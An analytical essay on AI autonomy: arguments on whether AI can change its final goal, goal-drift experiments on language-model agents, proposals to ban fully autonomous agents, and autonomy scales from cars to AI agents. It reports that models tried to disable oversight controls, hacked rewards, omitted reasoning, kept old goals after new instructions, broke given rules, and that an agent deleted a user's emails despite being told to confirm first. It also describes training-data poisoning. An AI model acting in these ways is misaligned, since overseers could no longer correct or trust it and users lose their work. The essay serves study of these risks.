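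Some of Totschnig's four sources support his argument better than others. If values exist objectively, an AI might discover them as it discovers facts of physics, but it would change its goal only if recognising a value also moved it to act. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether recognising a value must have that effect. If values come from an agent's own will, and the AI's will is set on paper clips, it is unclear what the AI could discover that would change its goal.

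### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This differs from the finality argument, which is about whether an agent will keep the goal it has. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence places no restrictions on goals, but points out that Bostrom's convergence argument still needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

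A good way to defend the orthogonality thesis is to describe how someone could build a very intelligent machine with an arbitrary goal. A very intelligent machine must be able to work out how to achieve goals it does not share, or it could not predict what a burglar would do. It could therefore work out which action would produce the most paper clips. If someone connected it to a simple program that repeatedly queries it for that action and carries out each answer, the combined system would plan as well as the original machine and would pursue paper clips.

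The planner's information may include every argument against making paper clips, but the program queries it only about means. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why the planner could not exist, or why it would stop working once somebody connected it to the program.

This defence is a serious problem for Totschnig's claim that "we can be sure" a general AI will not pursue just any goal people give it. If even one design would do so, intelligence alone is no guarantee. But the defence does not show that every design would. If the planner could rewrite the program, or if the machine acquired its values and knowledge together in training, its goals might well change as it learned. Totschnig's more modest claim, that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI, therefore still holds, but nobody can rule out a paper clip AI either.

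### Acting on coherent reasons

Totschnig asks how confident people can be that a fully autonomous AI would choose to respect them. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, also start from Kant, but they conclude that respect for others is part of autonomy. They argue that an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. They take ethical principles to be conditions that coherent reasons must meet, so they hold that no autonomous action is unethical.

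For Hooker and Kim, an action can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. Someone who holds their breath to stop hiccups has a reason for doing so, but the hiccups have only a cause. A mosquito's bite also has only a biological cause, since we don't suppose that the mosquito deliberated. On this view, a machine would need reasons too, and a neural network's output doesn't qualify because it is only a cause of what the machine does.

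The third premise is the hardest to accept, and Hooker and Kim defend it with the generalization principle. This principle says that an agent must be able to believe, rationally, that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting the same way. For example, a self-driving ambulance might use its siren on routine trips to save time. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time. The designer can't avoid the problem by writing a separate rule for each route and hour, because the ambulance would still be using its siren for the same reason, to save time.

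The paper clip AI seems to pass this test, because if everyone who wanted more paper clips turned matter into paper clips, there would be more paper clips. Hooker and Kim's second principle, which forbids interfering with other agents' plans, might stop it. An agent that interferes with someone for a certain reason implies that others may interfere with its own plans for the same reason, and Hooker and Kim regard this as a contradiction.

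But an AI that cared only about paper clips might be willing to let others melt it down if they made more paper clips from it, and it could include this condition in its plans. Hooker and Kim accept that interference is not a violation when an agent has coherently consented to it in advance, so it is hard to find a contradiction in this AI's reasoning, even though its reasons are terrible.

Their definition also means that a harmful machine could never count as truly autonomous, only as "independent" of human control. Hooker and Kim want laws and standards to address independence and also require true autonomy. They note that a California law on driverless cars defines autonomy by independence alone. They do not claim to offer an engineering solution. Until somebody can test whether a machine has coherent reasons for its actions, its owner would still need a way to switch it off.

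### Whose goals are they?

A machine could have goals that nobody specified but that still aren't its own in any deep sense. In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler asks what a machine would need to pursue self-generated goals that diverge from humanity's. He starts with three conditions from Margaret Boden. The machine's own experience should be able to change the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, those mechanisms should emerge from within the machine instead of from an external design, and the machine should be able to reflect on and modify them.

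Boden's second condition is the least familiar. Wheeler illustrates it with a computer simulation in which birds form flocks and steer around obstacles, although each bird follows only three simple rules about its neighbours. No part of the program describes a flock. Wheeler says self-organisation is not enough for autonomy, since simple systems can organise themselves this way.

All three conditions are matters of degree, so Wheeler treats them as the axes of an "autonomy space" in which machines can rank higher or lower. He adds that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in response to experience and evidence. This resembles Totschnig's view, but for Wheeler a machine can count as partly autonomous without abandoning its final goal.

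Wheeler suggests one way to make the demand less daunting. Philosophers use the term "pro-attitudes" for the desires, values and beliefs that express an agent's approval or preference, and many think these partly make up the self. Wheeler cites a proposal that the brain adopts new pro-attitudes by Bayesian inference, which AI already uses to update beliefs. It is easier to see how this works for beliefs than for desires. Dark clouds are evidence that it will rain, but not that one should want to stay dry. Like Totschnig's argument about validity, the proposal therefore doesn't explain how an agent gets from learning a fact to wanting something.

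Wheeler also asks what makes a life-plan the agent's own, and says the answer probably requires a theory of the self. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson doubts that current machines have anything such a theory could apply to. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, she calls the idea of robots that proactively determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She describes a chatbot as a model derived from human culture, with a small memory for each user and "guardrails" that its makers designed and trained to suppress bad answers. She considers such products "by no means autonomous".

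The origin of a chatbot's behaviour does not settle whether it governs itself. People also get most of their values from their culture, and few would say this alone prevents them from governing themselves. Bryson's concern about accountability is more convincing because it does not depend on a theory of the self. She argues that AI is something companies produce, and that talk of autonomous machines can obscure who is responsible for them. In a pilot study she cites, people who could see a robot's plans understood it better and judged it less autonomous.

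### Goal drift in language-model agents

Totschnig wrote in 2020 that existing machines kept their goals because each understood only a limited domain. A self-driving car could not learn anything that might make it question the value of driving. Language models are trained on text about almost every subject, including the philosophy of value, so they are a better test of his prediction. Researchers have begun to measure "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given.

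Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, set its goal as either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. They tested four models with 20 random variations of the simulation. Drift scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models firmly to ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

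Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They calculated drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

If a fund's goal is profit and it has 70% of its budget in profitable stocks and 30% in green ones, its drift is 0.3. In ten runs of 30 steps each, the newer models hardly drifted, even under pressure.

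The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued its drift over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to maximising profit. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the green stocks they already held.

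An AI investor that says its goal is profit and buys profitable stocks, but forgets to sell its old ones, has not changed its final goal. The models may have been copying the earlier behaviour in their context. Arike and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing an agent's earlier replies with random text, and found that more of this text led to more drift. They considered the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

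Menon and colleagues also tested what happened when the developer changed the goal. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This looks like the persistence that the finality argument predicts, but the models may not have noticed the new instruction. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal.

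Their hospital simulation is more relevant to Totschnig's argument about validity. The system prompt told the models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while administrators' messages and patients' deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models still put the insured patients first. A model that could judge a goal by its underlying values and drop it when it failed would have had good reason to do so here. But there were only five runs, and a model might have followed the rule because it recognised the hospital as fictional.

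Coding agents gave a different result. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a rule to follow throughout a series of 12 programming tasks, and ran each version of the experiment ten times. When the rule favoured speed over security and comments in the code argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. The other two models rarely broke either of these rules.

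This is closer to what Totschnig describes, because GPT-5 mini seems to have set aside a goal in favour of a stronger value. But its developers presumably put that value there through training, whether or not they expected this result. The rule was also not a final goal. An employee who refuses an unsafe order has not changed her deepest values and may be acting on them.

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only goals from prompts, not goals that a model acquired in training. To show that a model had changed its final goal, researchers would first have to identify that goal. They would then have to show that the model adopted a different goal because of what it had learned, without further training or pressure from a prompt, and that it had not just found a better interpretation of the old one. None of these experiments establishes that the models had a final goal.

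## Two proposals to forbid fully autonomous AI

Two position papers from 2025 argue against building fully autonomous AI. One is about machines that develop their own objectives, though nobody has yet shown that a language model can change its final goal. The other is about programs that write and run their own code, and many programmers now use such programs every day.

The paper about code comes from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how far the model controls the program around it. Their five levels are easiest to follow with an example, here an invented bicycle shop that uses a language model to deal with its email:

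| Level | What the model decides | At the bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of each email |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | The model sorts emails into orders and complaints, which the program handles differently |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | The model looks up order 4417 |
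| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | The model looks up the order, issues a refund and writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes and runs a program to find out why refunds have doubled |

Their best argument for stopping short of the top level is about security. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can use. The shop's programmer can read the functions, see that none of them deletes customer records, and be fairly sure that the agent won't delete any. An agent that writes its own code isn't limited to those functions, and it may open a security hole that nobody foresaw.

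The ranking is a poorer guide to other harms because it leaves out what the agent can access and whether anyone is watching. A multi-step agent with a refund function could give away the shop's money all weekend while the staff are at home. A top-level agent might only write ten lines of code to add up a column, with the owner checking every line before it runs. The levels mostly measure solution autonomy, whereas the paper's central claim is that people face more risk as *users* give up control.

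### How they judged the risks

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of AI agents from research papers, product pages and one of Google's AI-generated search summaries. For each of 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, they then discussed what agents might improve or make worse, and judged whether the risk rises with the agent's level of autonomy.

On safety, they argue that steps that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination, and that an agent might devise a way around a guardrail. An agent that can operate a computer through the same interface a person uses might also delete files or spend money on a stored credit card without triggering a warning. Their judgement on efficiency is mixed, because an agent that completes more of the work can also leave people with more errors to find.

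If every step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, an agent will get through 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). This is a reason to worry more about multi-step agents than about a single tool call, but it doesn't justify worrying more about agents that write code, which might even make fewer lasting errors if they also write tests to catch them.

The paper therefore gives reasons to believe that risk rises with autonomy, but it does not measure the increase. Measuring it would require giving the same model the same tasks and access at each level of autonomy and counting what went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues write that their analysis "reveals" the increase, a strong word for a conclusion based on judgements.

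Their treatment of fairness shows how much the assessment depends on who makes it. In the main text, they judge the benefits and risks for fairness to be largely the same at every level of autonomy because both come from the underlying model. But in the appendix, the lowest level has fairness rules that people can verify, and the highest has biases that nobody can detect or correct. They also conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit, but the appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate as benefits. They may mean that no benefit is worth the risk, which is easier to defend.

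They end with a false alarm from 1980, when American warning computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a ban on the top level would not have applied to these computers, because they were not writing code.

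### A coding agent in a restricted environment

In the paper's table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if the model creates and executes new code, but the definition in the text also requires the agent to do so "beyond predefined constraints".

Suppose the bicycle shop's website crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, and a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent writes and runs a script that places an order for a Mr O'Brien to reproduce the crash. It then repairs the faulty function and runs the tests. The agent works in a restricted environment that contains a copy of the website's code but has no internet access, customer data or connection to the live website. The programmer reads the changes before using them.

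This agent is fully autonomous according to the table, because it wrote new code and ran it, but probably not according to the text, because it stayed within limits that somebody had set beforehand. A law that copied the table would therefore forbid an everyday way of repairing software, which a law based on the text would probably allow.

The text doesn't specify which constraints matter. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, generated with Google's Gemini model, a reader pointed out that all software runs within some constraints, including the laws of physics. If those count, no agent is fully autonomous and the ban forbids nothing. If the constraints are the functions that developers prepared, any new code goes beyond them and Mr O'Brien's script is forbidden after all.

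A more useful reading is that developers should not release an agent without effective limits on what it can do. This reading best fits the paper's assessment of the risks. The appendix lists unrestricted access to data and security boundaries that "completely break down" among the features of the top level. The agent that fixed the website had neither feature. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reliable ways to override agents and clear boundaries for them, which a restricted environment can help provide. A law based on this reading would have to specify the limits, such as which files an agent may change and which accounts it may use, and could largely ignore who wrote the code.

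Such limits can fail. The agent may find a gap in them, or the programmer may approve a faulty repair and put it on the live website himself. How the developer imposes the limits also matters. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a post by someone who had told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting their emails anyway, and they had to run to the computer because they could not stop it from their phone.

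The owner's instruction was a predefined constraint in the ordinary sense, but the agent could ignore it. An email account that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have been a better constraint. An agent also doesn't need to write a new program to delete emails, so a multi-step agent with a delete function, one level below the banned level, could have done the same damage.

### A ban on setting objectives without oversight

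In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Tosin Adewumi and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden adopt three levels of autonomy that Bernard Zeigler described in 1990 for intelligent control systems. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that someone has set. At level 2 it can adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it can develop its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

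The two papers would therefore forbid different machines:

| System | Writes and runs new code | Does so beyond predefined constraints | Develops its own objectives without oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a restricted environment, with a programmer reviewing its work | yes | probably not | no |
| Unattended coding agent with free use of its owner's computer and accounts | yes | probably | depends on what counts as an objective |
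| Unsupervised robot that chooses its own final goal but uses only prepared functions | no | no | yes |
| The same robot under responsible oversight | no | no | no |

The entry for the unattended coding agent is uncertain because Zeigler does not specify what kind of objective the third level requires. A coding agent that decides to write a test has set itself an objective, though only as a means to the programmer's. If that is enough, most coding agents are at level 3. Adewumi and colleagues seem to mean something more fundamental, since they discuss an AI that replaces the goal people gave it and cite Totschnig's argument that this is possible.

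Mitchell and colleagues cite Totschnig too, for the view that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous. They infer that companies trying to build it are acting against the paper's proposal. But Totschnig was writing about machines that can change their final goal, and a machine could do that without writing any code. Mitchell and colleagues also reply that people should keep some control over any such AI, and that point does not depend on how full autonomy is defined.

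The Swedish proposal depends mainly on the term "responsible human oversight". Adewumi and colleagues leave developers and other stakeholders to decide what it requires in each field. A developer might have a person approve every action or just read a log once a week, and they do not say whether the weekly reading would be enough.

They also use the term inconsistently. They call oversight "essential for fully autonomous AI", although by their own definition an AI with responsible oversight is not fully autonomous. They consider a level 2 weapon without oversight an existential threat, so the danger they fear begins below level 3. The paper makes more sense as a demand for oversight wherever an AI could do serious harm.

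### The arguments for oversight

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments, the most serious of which is that an AI might replace its assigned goal with one that is harmful to humanity. If nobody could intervene, the result might be catastrophic. That conditional claim is hard to dispute, but they also say that researchers have recently observed agents modifying their goals, citing 2024 experiments by Alexander Meinke and colleagues. Adewumi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the models in these experiments tried to disable controls on their behaviour when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. That looks more like pursuing a goal too persistently than changing it. It is still a good reason to supervise such models, including those that never develop an objective of their own.

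Another argument is that people who check a model only by reading its written reasoning may miss problems. Researchers have found that models sometimes leave out part of what led them to an answer. A related worry is reward hacking, as when the vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt to clean it up again. Training a system to raise its score does not inherently discourage deception if deception scores better.

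Their security argument also applies to AI at every level. An attacker can slip manipulated examples into a neural network's training data, and in some experiments fewer than 50 were enough to cause targeted misbehaviour. The network's overall performance barely changed, so an ordinary test might not reveal the attack. Adewumi and colleagues add that such an AI is arguably not autonomous, since an outsider has influenced it. This is a sensible use of the word, but if the compromised AI is not autonomous, the attack is an odd argument against autonomy.

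The argument from incident numbers is weaker. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a count of AI incidents that stayed below 100 for just over seven years and then rose to more than 600 after February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The count is based on media reports, and both AI use and press interest in AI grew at the same time. It also does not separate incidents by level of autonomy, and a chatbot that gives someone bad advice need not have developed any objectives.

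### Their answers to critics

Adewumi and colleagues answer six counterarguments. One is that people slow down progress, and they reply that removing people from the work would make them redundant and deprive them of a sense of worth. Other critics point to earlier industrial revolutions, when social insurance and bargaining rights helped to turn job losses into later gains. Adewumi and colleagues treat combining automation with such policies as a form of human oversight, but unemployment benefits do not stop a machine from doing harm.

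Adewumi and colleagues have a better answer to people who would simply build friendly AI. Many developers already try to do this by training models on human feedback, but that training can itself encourage reward hacking or flattery. They also cite research that found that helpfulness and harmlessness partly conflict. For example, a model that answers every question about poisons would help murderers as well as toxicologists.

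Other critics point to existing safety measures. OpenAI had more than 100 outside experts test its model GPT-4o for weaknesses before release, and Anthropic reported a 95% reduction in harmful outputs from training a model on written principles. Adewumi and colleagues praise these measures but argue that they do not guarantee safety.

Human oversight doesn't guarantee safety either, and two of the proposals' own arguments help explain why. People who trust AI too readily may approve its decisions without examining them, and incomplete explanations make those decisions harder to examine. An overseer could therefore miss an important mistake. Oversight may still be useful, but its supporters should have to show that it works, as they ask of other safety measures.

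They also reject Hooker and Kim's claim that truly autonomous machines are ethical, arguing that people are autonomous and often behave badly. But under Hooker and Kim's definition, people who behave badly are not acting autonomously, so more examples of bad human behavior will not settle the disagreement.

### The case for machines that keep learning

Adewumi and colleagues name one group of researchers who want AI to be fully autonomous. In *AI Autonomy* (2022), Liu, Mazumder and colleagues argue that agents should learn on their own initiative after deployment, instead of waiting for engineers to retrain them, and should adapt to circumstances they were not prepared for. An earlier paper, *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021), goes further and argues that any truly intelligent system must have this ability.

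Their main example is a robot that greets hotel guests. It says hello by name to John, whom it knows. When it meets a stranger, it asks his name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise him as David. To decide whether a face is new, it can compare the face with those of all *k* guests it already knows:

novelty = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₖ)

Each *d* measures how different the face is from the robot's pictures of one guest. The robot treats the face as new if the smallest difference reaches a threshold γ. Suppose γ is 5, and a face differs by 9 from John's pictures and by 7 from Maria's. The smallest difference is 7, so the robot introduces itself. If John shaves off his beard and now differs by 6 from his old pictures, and no other guest is a closer match, the robot will ask his name again. Raising γ to 6.5 would prevent this, but the robot would then be more likely to greet a stranger as John.

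Liu and colleagues don't think the robot should learn everything new it encounters. It should ignore a stranger without luggage, who may be delivering something, and tell an employee if an unfamiliar animal walks in. It also has to assess the risk of each response. If it can't identify what it sees, it takes a low-risk default action such as doing nothing.

This robot would probably be legal under both proposals. It learns new faces and words, but its task remains greeting guests, and it doesn't need to write code. It also asks people for help very often. Liu and colleagues mainly want designer independence, extended to learning that the machine starts for itself, so their use of "fully autonomous" is closer to Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy than to what either proposal would ban.

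There is still disagreement about safety, because testing the robot does not cover what it learns afterwards. In a hotel, its mistakes may do little harm, but Liu and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that meets a black patch on the road. The car might ask its passenger, who identifies the patch as tar, or it might copy the car in front. It may cross many such patches safely and then skid on one, after which it should treat them as more dangerous.

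Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a car's wrong response can be fatal, and that learning by trial and error is extremely difficult in the real world because the car cannot undo its actions. They want the car to assess the risk of each decision and learn from its mistakes, but it can learn from a skid only after skidding. Adewumi and colleagues point to such risks as a weakness of the proposal. But a car that cannot learn after deployment may make the same mistake on every patch of tar until its engineers intervene. As a compromise, each car could collect experiences while engineers test any new behaviour before the cars use it, though this would give up the independence from engineers that Liu and colleagues want.

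To show that the idea is feasible, they built a much safer system, a chatbot called CML that learns new ways of phrasing commands. A developer writes a few sample commands for each available action, and the chatbot matches the user's words to them. It might learn that "kill the lights" means switching off the lamps, but the developer still decides what the program can do to the lamps.

### Replies to the bans

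*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites the Hugging Face proposal among the warnings about autonomous agents, but treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. The same model could therefore be used in a banned agent or a permitted one, which makes banning a whole class of agents less attractive than setting rules about when an agent must stop and ask.

Readers of the Hugging Face page have raised other objections. One posted a critique, generated by DeepSeek's R1 model, that the paper ignores how tired people get when they monitor fast decisions. Someone replied that the critique was wrong but plausible, and that the reader's willingness to trust it proved the paper's point. The objection about fatigue is reasonable regardless of its source.

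Another reader argued that no agent can be truly autonomous, because its code and everything that follows from it come from human developers. By this definition, neither ban would forbid anything, even though an agent built by humans can still delete an inbox. In a further comment, a reader asked who is accountable when an agent causes harm. For the deleted emails, that might be the owner, who gave the agent access, or the developer, whose program let it continue without the confirmation the owner had asked for.

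## Levels of autonomy, from driving to AI agents

A ban needs one line between what is allowed and what is not, but a scale has several, so a regulator can attach different duties to different machines. The best-known scale is for cars, and some scales for AI agents borrow from it. SAE International first issued the car scale in 2014 as J3016, and the current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026).

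The scale has six levels, based on how a person and a machine share the work of driving. This work includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. Somebody or something also has to take over when the system fails or can't cope with the conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over if the system can't continue | Conditions |
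|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, after an alert or an obvious malfunction | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | All those in which people can drive |

The most important change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver must supervise all the time, even if the car has steered and braked for an hour without a mistake. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must be ready to take over when the car alerts them, and at Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over.

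The last column shows the operational design domain, SAE's term for the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed to handle. It is the driving version of a defined scope. Even Level 5 is limited to conditions in which a person could drive, so a car could still qualify as Level 5 if it stopped at a flooded street.

A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car may be at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 2 on the open road. The level also depends on the roles the designers gave the human and the system, regardless of what people do in practice. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. SAE adds that the scale is not a safety standard. A bad Level 4 system could crash more often than a good Level 2 system with an alert driver.

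### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

SAE International's 2021 edition of the standard lists "autonomous" as a term to avoid. Researchers in robotics and AI had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but other people stretched it until it meant the same as "automated". SAE objects that this broader usage hides whether a car depends on outside help. If a car needs data from a traffic centre to do its job, SAE would call it cooperative.

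SAE's other objection comes from law, where autonomy means self-government. Even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its user's commands, so it does not govern itself. Totschnig objected to the engineers' use of the word for a similar reason.

### What Level 4 promises

A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a defined scope. A robotaxi, for example, might operate only in the centre of one city, in rain but not in snow. Within those limits the car does all the driving, and the passenger can read or sleep. If it starts to snow halfway through a trip, a Level 3 car could prompt someone to take over. The robotaxi can't rely on its passenger, who may not have a licence, so it has to find a safe place to stop without help, even if that is short of the destination.

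People the passenger never sees may also be involved. In August 2026, the AVSC (2026), an industry group for automated vehicle safety, published guidance on training remote assistants for cars at Levels 4 and 5. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reported that the 2021 revision of the standard distinguished remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant might suggest a way around a blocked lane, while a remote driver steers the car.

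Remote assistance does not lower a car's level as long as the car still does the driving and can stop safely if nobody answers. One company's cars might need advice on one trip in a thousand and another's on every trip, and both could be at Level 4. The level describes who drives, so it is a poor measure of how much human work the service requires.

Waymo became the first company to offer taxis at this level in 2020, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. No system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026.

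### What a loose name can cost

A misleading name is most dangerous at Level 2, where the car seems to drive itself but the driver still has to watch the road. Kommersant lists Tesla among the makers of Level 2 systems, yet Tesla sold its system under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers. In December 2025, the department upheld the complaint and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and the department withdrew the threat in February 2026. By then, Tesla had also added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving", which makes the driver's role clearer.

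Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.9" and "quasi-autonomous" driving, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. SAE has good reason not to have a Level 2.9. Either the driver or the car has to watch the road, and a driver who hears "L2.9" can't tell which.

In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi province, killing a family of three. The car had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators named the driver's over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. This does not prove that advertising misled the driver, but it is easy to rely too much on such a system. Even Kommersant's guide nicknames Level 2 "hands off", though it also explains that the driver has to pay constant attention.

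China's industry ministry has since issued mandatory standards for Level 2 systems, effective January 2027, and for Level 3 and 4 systems, effective that July. City News Service reports that carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. Until now, they have often avoided blame after a crash by arguing that the system was only an assistant and the driver had not paid attention.

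### Grading an agent by what its user does

A car has one main task and an obvious place for the person in charge to sit. An AI agent may book flights in the morning and repair software in the afternoon, so anyone who designs a scale for agents first has to decide what to count. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, count the user's involvement. Their running example is a user who asks for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022:

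| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something important |
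| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its activity log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so the agent has the same model and tools at every level. A developer can require a highly capable agent to ask permission before every click, or let a mediocre one run for hours without approval.

Their top level, Level 5, is unusual because it rules out the opportunity for users to take part as well as the need. An agent would no longer qualify if its developer added a box for user suggestions, even if nobody used it. A robotaxi, by contrast, can have a button for calling the company and still be SAE Level 4.

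Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools affect its agency because they determine what it can do. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator does a huge number of sums in the background without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent, which has many tools but often stops to ask for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy.

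The distinction gives developers two ways to make an agent safer. Suppose the second agent can send emails and make payments. The developer could remove the payment tool, which reduces its agency, or require the user to approve each payment, which reduces its autonomy. Approval works only if the user reads what they approve, while removing the tool prevents payments even when the user isn't paying attention. The calculator agent may be less worrying despite its higher level, unless someone uses its results to set a drug dose.

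Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester chooses a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If the agent falls short, the tester adds the approvals a Level 4 user would give, then the advice a Level 3 user would give, and so on until it passes. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 50% alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice is at Level 3.

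This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which may differ from how much involvement its designer planned. It therefore partly measures ability, which the scale was meant to leave out. A weak agent needs more help to reach the pass mark, so it gets a lower level even if its designer intended it to run alone. Conversely, an agent designed to consult people might carry on when nobody replies, pass the first round and be rated Level 5.

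An older scale uses some of the same names in a different order. *Defining AI Agents* describes five levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. The consultant AI, at Level 2, is fairly passive and gives advice when a person asks for it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is the consultant, at Level 3, and a fairly independent agent asks the user for advice.

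Morris and colleagues also connect autonomy more closely with ability, since they expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as AI improves. They associate different levels with different risks. For instance, people who use AI as a tool may lose skills such as spelling, while AI acting as an expert could displace workers on a large scale.

### Grading an agent by how much it does alone

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's scale more directly. It defines an agent's principal as the person or system that directs it. At A.0, an agent can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of them, though the principal must be ready to take control at any time. An A.3 agent does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent can do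 all tasks in certain circumstances, and an A.5 agent can do all tasks without oversight or control.

The word "tasks" is hard to apply in the adaptation. SAE can list the parts of driving and ask who performs each one, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks, so it is unclear what a majority of them would be. An agent that handles nine out of ten customer emails alone might be at A.3, but if the tenth is always about a lawsuit, its principal still does most of the difficult work.

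The gradings also depend heavily on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a Waymo car at A.4. They put AlphaGo at A.3, although it chooses every move itself, because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But people also start a Waymo trip by ordering it, and the company's staff can help with unusual situations, so it is hard to see why this kind of human involvement should put AlphaGo at a lower level.

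They consider A.5 undesirable in most cases because the principal would lose control. They would make an exception only if a system's effects were wholly contained, its abilities were limited and it reliably acted as people wanted. A program that designs bridges in a sealed simulation might qualify if its designs were never used to build real ones.

### Knowing when to hand over

On both of these scales, a confident but foolish agent could rank high. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, makes it harder for such an agent to do so by requiring some self-knowledge. Her scale is also based on the levels for cars. At L0, a factory arm repeats fixed movements even if the part is missing, and at L1, a grammar checker suggests corrections. An L2 agent acts alone on well-defined parts of a task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that maps and cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles.

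An L3 agent can also decide when to return control to a person. Her example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A robot that stitched just as neatly but kept going despite the bleeding would not meet this condition. At L4 an agent has continuous full autonomy but a person can override it, and at L5 it has full autonomy in all conditions.

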